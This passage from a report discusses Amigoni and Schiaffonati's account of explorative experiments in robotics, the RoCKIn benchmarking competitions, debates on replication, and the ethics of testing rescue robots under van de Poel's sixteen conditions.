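They also found tests with four explorative purposes: to see what a parameter does, to confirm a designer's expectation, to understand a robot's behaviour, and to try a robot outside the settings it was designed for. For example, the builders of a jazz-playing robot measured how loudly it struck when they activated its strikers for different lengths of time. Another team gave a food-handling robot tofu, a category it had not been trained on. Amigoni and Schiaffonati believe that exploration can overlap with Tedre's kinds of experiment, so one test can be both a comparison and an exploration.

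The eleven papers show that such tests exist and that prize juries did not object to them, but not how common the tests are in robotics as a whole, because prize papers are unusual and all of these came from one branch of the field. Amigoni and Schiaffonati also did the sorting themselves, picking out passages that fitted categories whose boundaries they call "rather fuzzy".

The sample is weakest on the most important feature of explorative experiments, the repeated rounds of testing and redesign that are supposed to improve a robot. In a footnote, Amigoni and Schiaffonati say that most of the papers only hint at these rounds and describe only the final, successful tests in detail, so the sample contains little direct evidence of exploration as they define it. Evidence that prize winners work this way would also not show that they should.

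### Results from one setting and performance in another

In *Toward generalization of experimental results for autonomous robots* (2017), Amigoni, Luperto and Schiaffonati returned to a problem left open in 2009. They argued that a robot's performance in one test setting is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. In their view, one of the main causes is that researchers test robots in settings that do not represent the places where the robots will work. They surveyed the settings researchers were using and proposed ways to make them more representative.

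Amigoni's own test of exploration strategies for rescue robots illustrates the problem: either of its two buildings alone would have given a misleading picture.

In the later paper *Predicting Performance of SLAM Algorithms*, Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni (2021) try to predict how well a mapping algorithm will perform in a building before the robot enters it. They run the algorithm in many simulated environments, record its performance in each, and build a model that relates performance to the environments' geometrical features. The model then uses the same features of an unseen building to estimate how well the algorithm will perform there. The estimates depend on how realistic the simulations are, but they let researchers replace a single result from one building with a relationship that others can test.

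This work is also relevant to the argument for explorative experiments, which depends on designers being unable to predict what their robots will do. As such predictions improve, designers can more often state a hypothesis in advance and run an ordinary controlled test. In 2022 Schiaffonati said these attempts at prediction were only beginning.

### RoCKIn and competitions as experiments

While developing these ideas, Amigoni and Schiaffonati also helped design more controlled tests for RoCKIn, a European project that ran robot competitions between 2013 and 2015 and tried to make them work as scientific benchmarks. One contest took place in a mock factory and the other in a furnished flat, the home of an imaginary elderly woman called Granny Annie.

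*Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) explains that the organisers scored whole tasks and single functions separately. In one task, the robot had to come when Annie called, understand her commands, operate the right devices and bring her the right objects. Judges disqualified any robot that hit Annie and ranked the rest by how many of these goals they achieved. They broke ties first by penalties, for example for bumping into furniture, and then by time, so a clumsy robot that completed the task ranked above a careful one that completed half of it.

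A robot that brings Annie the wrong object may have misheard her or failed to recognise the object, and the task score does not distinguish the two. So the organisers also tested speech understanding separately, with the same commands for every team. In the first run, the leading team's robot identified the action in a command, such as fetching, with 76% accuracy, but the objects and places with only 28%.

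The scoring was less sound statistically. Each team's best run decided its rank, although Amigoni and his co-authors had warned in 2009 that best results are harder to reproduce than averages. In the object recognition test, the top two teams scored 0.90 and 0.80 on ten objects, a difference of one object. The organisers kept data from all the runs so that researchers could analyse more than the best ones, but only 52 of the 76 runs in 2014 produced complete data. The organisers acknowledged that this was too little data for a statistical analysis.

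In his slides, Amigoni matches competitions to Tedre's kinds of experiment. He considers a robot football league a feasibility experiment and partly a trial. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American disaster-response contest, could work as a field experiment, and RoCKIn comes close to a comparison experiment. He classes none of them as controlled experiments. Competing robots usually differ in many ways, so a win does not show which difference mattered. RoCKIn's function tests reduce this problem. In the object recognition test, for example, the organisers positioned the robots beforehand, so poor navigation did not lose them points.

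### The case for stricter replication

The roboticist Fabio Bonsignorio has long campaigned for stricter experimental standards. In *Conditions for Replicable Experiments and Performance Comparison in Robotics Research*, the outline of a 2012 workshop, he asked how robotics could produce results that others can replicate, refute and compare using measures the whole field accepts. He later argued in Robohub's *Replicable and measureable robotics research* that researchers now had concrete guidelines to follow and no more excuses for "proof by video" and "it worked once in my lab". Few seem to have followed those guidelines, since Faragasso and Bonsignorio (2023) found that good reproducibility practices were still not mainstream in AI and robotics.

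Amigoni and Schiaffonati share much of this programme. They presented an early version of their survey at the 2012 workshop, and in 2018 Bonsignorio wrote a paper with Amigoni and others on predicting robot performance. Bonsignorio and Schiaffonati differ in emphasis, since he wants robotics to meet the standards of science and she doubts that all of those standards suit engineering.

In 2016, Amigoni and Schiaffonati noted that the limited repeatability and reproducibility of explorative experiments could lead to over-optimistic readings of the results, and said they would address this objection later. Schiaffonati's 2022 article comes closest to a reply. She argues that engineers test whether an artifact does its job, so they need a different framework from scientists, who test theories. She also calls rigorous experimentation essential, but does not explain how to guard against over-optimism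 when a result is hard to repeat.

A more general argument for exploring first comes from *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, a paper that is not about robotics. It argues that most reported experiments are not ready for replication, and that researchers first need either a precise theory or a systematic exploration of the conditions that affect the result. On this view, explorative experiments prepare for replication, and a team that stops after exploring leaves the work unfinished.

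The remaining objections are this report's own and do not come from the published debate. One is that the label "explorative" could excuse weak testing. The definition sets no minimum for what a team must measure or report, so a team could run a handful of trials with no rival system for comparison and still call the work explorative. Requiring teams to report every round of testing, including the failures, would help and would fit the idea of repeated refinement.

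Another objection is that a lack of theory does not necessarily mean a lack of control. In Hansson's own example, the painkiller trial, doctors can test a drug without fully understanding how it works because they assign patients to treatments at random and hide who received which. Roboticists can borrow some of these methods, for instance by testing two versions of a robot in random order and having someone who does not know which is which score the results.

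Finally, designers often test their own robots out of habit or to save money, though someone else could do it. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), a project that tests AI models on real robots, three groups of people ran the same tests on two tasks. One group had a strong incentive to get good results. Its members placed objects in ways that looked random but made the next run easier, and they got better results than the other groups. Designers have a similar incentive when they test their own robots.

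## Ethics and governance of robots and AI

If designers can find out what a robot does only by running it in its real surroundings, the people there become part of the test, whether or not they agreed. In *Ethics for robots as experimental technologies*, Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2018) ask how such tests can be acceptable. Their example is robots that search for disaster victims, and they draw on the DARPA Robotics Challenge and the nuclear emergency at Fukushima.

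Amigoni had been writing about ethics since his doctorate. He lists a 1999 paper with Schiaffonati and Marco Somalvico, *Some Ethical Aspects of Agency Machines based on Artificial Intelligence*, for the ETHICOMP conference on computing ethics in Rome. "Agency" again means a whole multiagent system. The three also wrote on the "anthropological aspects" of AI for a 2001 meeting on mathematics teaching, and on human-centred intelligent systems in 2003.

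### Robots as experimental technologies

"Robot ethics" can mean different things. Roboethics, a term from a 2004 symposium, is the ethics of the people who design and use robots. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in contrast, argue that robots with growing responsibilities need moral decision-making of their own. The 2018 article is mostly about the people who build a robot, test it and decide where it may go.

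Amigoni and Schiaffonati base their argument on the idea of an experimental technology, one that people have too little experience operating to assess its social risks and benefits precisely. Any robot could count as one, but they apply the label mainly to autonomous robots in unstructured places. Industrial and medical robots work in more controlled settings, so their makers know more about how they behave.

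Experts usually deal with a new technology's risks by trying to foresee the harms, then writing rules or changing the design to prevent them. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations for autonomous and intelligent systems, partly takes this approach. But anticipation faces what David Collingridge described in 1980 as the control dilemma. Nobody can predict a technology's consequences while it is new, and once the bad ones appear, changing the course of its development is often very hard.

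Another option is to hold a technology back until its effects are known. Schiaffonati objects that this precautionary principle would stop any development with uncertain effects, which is true of a strict version. Milder versions require only safeguards in proportion to the possible harm, and the approach she and Amigoni recommend is fairly close to these.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati recommend incrementalism, in which developers introduce a robot gradually, watch for harm and improve the design before going further. Tests progress from laboratory mock-ups to real use. They want to combine this with anticipation, which makes sense because many harms can be foreseen without an experiment. For example, a designer can see that a heavy steel arm might injure someone and pad it before the first trial.

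Introducing robots gradually eases the control dilemma only for harms that show up early and on a small scale. For example, if a fire service relies on robots for ten years, it may stop training people to search without them, and no trial in a single building would reveal that.

The approach also depends on results carrying over from one stage to the next, and Amigoni and Schiaffonati had questioned a year earlier whether they do. Good results in small, empty buildings therefore give limited assurance about a large building with people inside.

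### Van de Poel's conditions for rescue robots

To decide when such experiments are acceptable, Amigoni and Schiaffonati used a framework that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel published in 2016. Its 16 conditions rest on four principles from medical ethics: avoid doing harm (non-maleficence), do good (beneficence), respect people's autonomy, and distribute burdens and benefits fairly (justice). In her 2022 article, Schiaffonati discusses how all 16 apply to rescue robots.

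| Principle | Condition | Schiaffonati's application to rescue robots |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Test in laboratories and controlled settings first |
| | Monitor data and risks while protecting privacy | An operator watches the robot constantly; victims' privacy needs new kinds of protection |
| | Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment | Fit a large red stop button |
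| | Contain risks as far as reasonably possible | Use soft materials on parts that handle victims |
| | Scale up deliberately | Start in small buildings without victims, then move to larger ones with victims |
| | Keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in | Avoid being stuck with wheeled robots where flying ones would work better |
| | Do not undermine resilience | Allow for victims being more vulnerable than trained operators |
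| Beneficence | Social benefits are reasonable to expect | Saving lives or protecting rescuers should make up for the risks |
| | Responsibilities are clear | Separate trained experimenters from the people exposed, and assign duties at each step |
| Autonomy and justice | Inform the people exposed | Use lights and sounds to make the robot noticeable |
| | A democratically legitimate body approves | Seek collective approval, which may be easier to get than each victim's consent |
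| | The people exposed can influence the experiment | Involve former victims in planning |
| | They can withdraw | Let a conscious victim refuse to be carried |
| | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly | Victims are very vulnerable, but the robots exist to help them |
| | Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed | Take care when a robot ranks victims for the rescuers |
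| | Harm is reversible, or else compensated | Pay compensation, much as insurance does |

In the 2018 article, Amigoni and Schiaffonati also say designers should provide a way to contain unexpected harm that a robot does during a test, for example by sending other robots to eliminate the dangerous one or to protect especially vulnerable people. That could help, but those robots would need testing too.

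Several of the conditions in the table are harder to meet in a collapsed building. A victim pinned under rubble cannot reach a red button to stop the robot, and an operator outside can stop it only while the radio link works. Amigoni's research includes exploration by robots that lose contact for part of a mission. A robot programmed to halt whenever it loses the link could not search the places where radio fails, and people may be trapped there.

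Fairness enters the design earlier than Schiaffonati's example suggests, because a robot has to find victims before it can rank them, and its exploration strategy determines whom it finds first. A robot that always goes to the nearest frontier will tend to find people near the entrance first. When Basilico and Amigoni chose by hand how much weight to give new area, distance and radio contact, they also influenced who would wait longest, although they presented the choice as technical.

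Schiaffonati calls the conditions provisional because some cannot apply in certain circumstances and experience should lead to revisions. Emergency work needs that flexibility. But she does not rank the conditions or say who may set one aside, so a team under pressure could drop whichever is least convenient.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Incrementalism relies on learning from failures, so it can't help the person harmed by the first failure. For example, a robot might dislodge a beam and kill someone before its designers learn how to prevent this.

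In van de Poel's framework, laboratory tests, deliberate scaling up and soft materials all make a fatal first failure less likely. After a death, the only remaining measure is compensation, which can support an injured survivor or a bereaved family but does not justify having run the test.

The justification has to come from the expected benefit. For rescue robots it can be strong, because victims may die if nobody finds them and human searchers risk their own lives. But by definition, nobody can precisely assess the benefits of an experimental technology, so the estimate is least reliable in the first deployments. Rescuers could reduce the harm from a wrong estimate by adding early robots to the normal human search without replacing any searchers.

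Rescue robots can meet van de Poel's conditions on benefit relatively easily, but his conditions on consent are very hard for them to meet. The owner of a household robot was probably safe at home before it arrived, so the expected benefit makes a serious injury much harder to justify than in rescue. But the owner can read about the risks, agree to them and send the robot back. Amigoni and Schiaffonati left consumer fields, including service and domestic robots, to future work.

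### People who did not agree to take part

Schiaffonati accepts that informed consent is impossible in an emergency, but each measure she proposes instead does only part of what consent does. Victims can learn from lights and sounds that a robot is nearby, but not what might go wrong. An unconscious victim can't use the right to refuse transport, and a trapped person with no other help available has little real choice.

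That means relying mostly on democratic approval. A public body can weigh the risks calmly before a disaster, on behalf of everyone who might be caught in one. But it might accept a risk to a few people for the benefit of the rest. The condition that the people exposed can influence the experiment is supposed to prevent this. Current victims cannot take part, so Schiaffonati suggests involving former ones. They would know things that engineers do not, such as how a machine sounds to someone lying in the dark. But they are all survivors, so the people whom a search failed to save would have no one to represent them.

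In some places, such as chemical plants, workers could learn about the robots and agree to their use before any emergency like a gas leak, though this would leave out visitors and neighbours. The framework replaces most individual consent with collective permission, which is easier to defend when a robot provides extra help than when it takes the place of a human rescuer the victim would have preferred.

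### Who judges whether a robot is ready

In explorative experiments, the designers often run the tests themselves. The condition on clear responsibilities separates experimenters from the people exposed to the robot, but not from the robot's designers. The person who decides that a robot is ready for an occupied building may therefore have spent years building it.

Outsiders could correct for this, but Amigoni and Schiaffonati set aside cases in which "nontechnical voices" take part in the evaluation when they discuss explorative experiments. The restriction is awkward in an article that applies van de Poel's framework, because one of his conditions is that the people exposed to an experiment have a say in carrying it out and evaluating it. Schiaffonati's later proposal about former victims partly addresses this problem.

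The body that gives democratic approval could also provide independent judgement. Schiaffonati does not specify which body this should be, what evidence it should see or whether it could halt a test that had begun. A fire service or a regulator would need to know these things first. In the essay *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, she acknowledges that how best to adopt the approach in practice is still an open problem.

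### Prediction and machine learning

Amigoni and Schiaffonati turned next to prediction, giving a talk on it in Seville in October 2018 and writing a chapter, *The Importance of Prediction in Designing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for the 2021 MIT Press book *Machines We Trust*. Schiaffonati explains in her 2022 article why prediction has become harder as AI has changed.

In the older approach to AI, a designer writes a model of the relevant part of the world, a program reasons with it, and the designer checks the result and corrects the model. For a chess program, the model includes the pieces and the legal moves. If the program plays badly, the designer can work out what to change, such as how it evaluates positions.

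With machine learning, the designer chooses only a family of models, such as neural networks, and the program builds the actual model from data. The designer cannot fully explain why the system reaches one answer instead of another. According to Schiaffonati, correcting the system then becomes mostly trial and error.

Schiaffonati cites experiments on place recognition, the ability of a vehicle or robot to tell where it is from what its camera sees. Networks trained to categorise whole scenes did better than networks trained to recognise objects, and the researchers could not have predicted this without running the tests. The data also cause problems, because developers often collect them in tidier places than those where the robot will work.

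She calls the result "severe uncertainty", meaning a lack of knowledge that is hard to express even as a probability. An insurer can price a risk of one accident in 10,000 missions, but nobody can price a kind of failure that no one has thought of.

This also weakens the case for incrementalism, which assumes that developers can use what they observe to improve the design. If they cannot tell why a learned system failed, a change may fix the failure they saw but create a new fault elsewhere. If a robot has operated safely for years and its maker then replaces the trained model, it is unclear how much of that experience still counts. A rule for experimental technologies would have to specify when a changed robot becomes experimental again.

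Trial and error also has physical limits. Schiaffonati points out that flying robots cannot survive many collisions, so developers often train them in simulation, where it is frequently unclear why a result should hold in the real world. Amigoni has addressed part of this problem by trying to predict how mapping software will perform in buildings it has not encountered. When such predictions are reliable, developers can find some failures before anyone is exposed to them.

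Other researchers have proposed studying intelligent machines much as behavioural scientists study animals, an approach called "machine behaviour". Schiaffonati prefers methods made for engineering.

### Standards and writing for the public

In June 2023, Amigoni and Schiaffonati gave a talk in Rome called *Complementing the normative approach of robot ethical standards: A methodological account*. A normative standard sets out what designers should do, while a methodological account describes how they test and gain knowledge. Schiaffonati makes a similar distinction in *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*. She supports regulation and efforts to design technology around human values, but argues that both also require understanding how engineers experiment.

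A standard might require a robot to be safe around people, but someone still has to decide which tests would show that, how many buildings to run them in, and what kinds of people should be present. Without those decisions, two companies could claim to meet the same standard based on very different evidence.

Amigoni has also written about these subjects for general readers in the Italian online magazine *Agenda Digitale*. He lists two 2018 articles with Schiaffonati and other colleagues, one on what robot autonomy is and how to measure it, the other on why robot competitions are useful to industry. In 2019 he and Davide Azzalini wrote about robots that cause damage and about anomaly detection. Such detection could help an operator meet van de Poel's conditions by making it easier to monitor a robot and decide when to stop it, although an alarm alone does not make the robot safe.

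In 2020 Amigoni wrote another article for the magazine, *Multiagent Systems: How we Govern Artificial Intelligence*. The following year he co-authored a medical journal article on distributed learning. The article presents the method as a way for hospitals and other centres to collaborate on AI while preserving privacy. Each centre can keep its patients' records and share only what its computers have learned from them.
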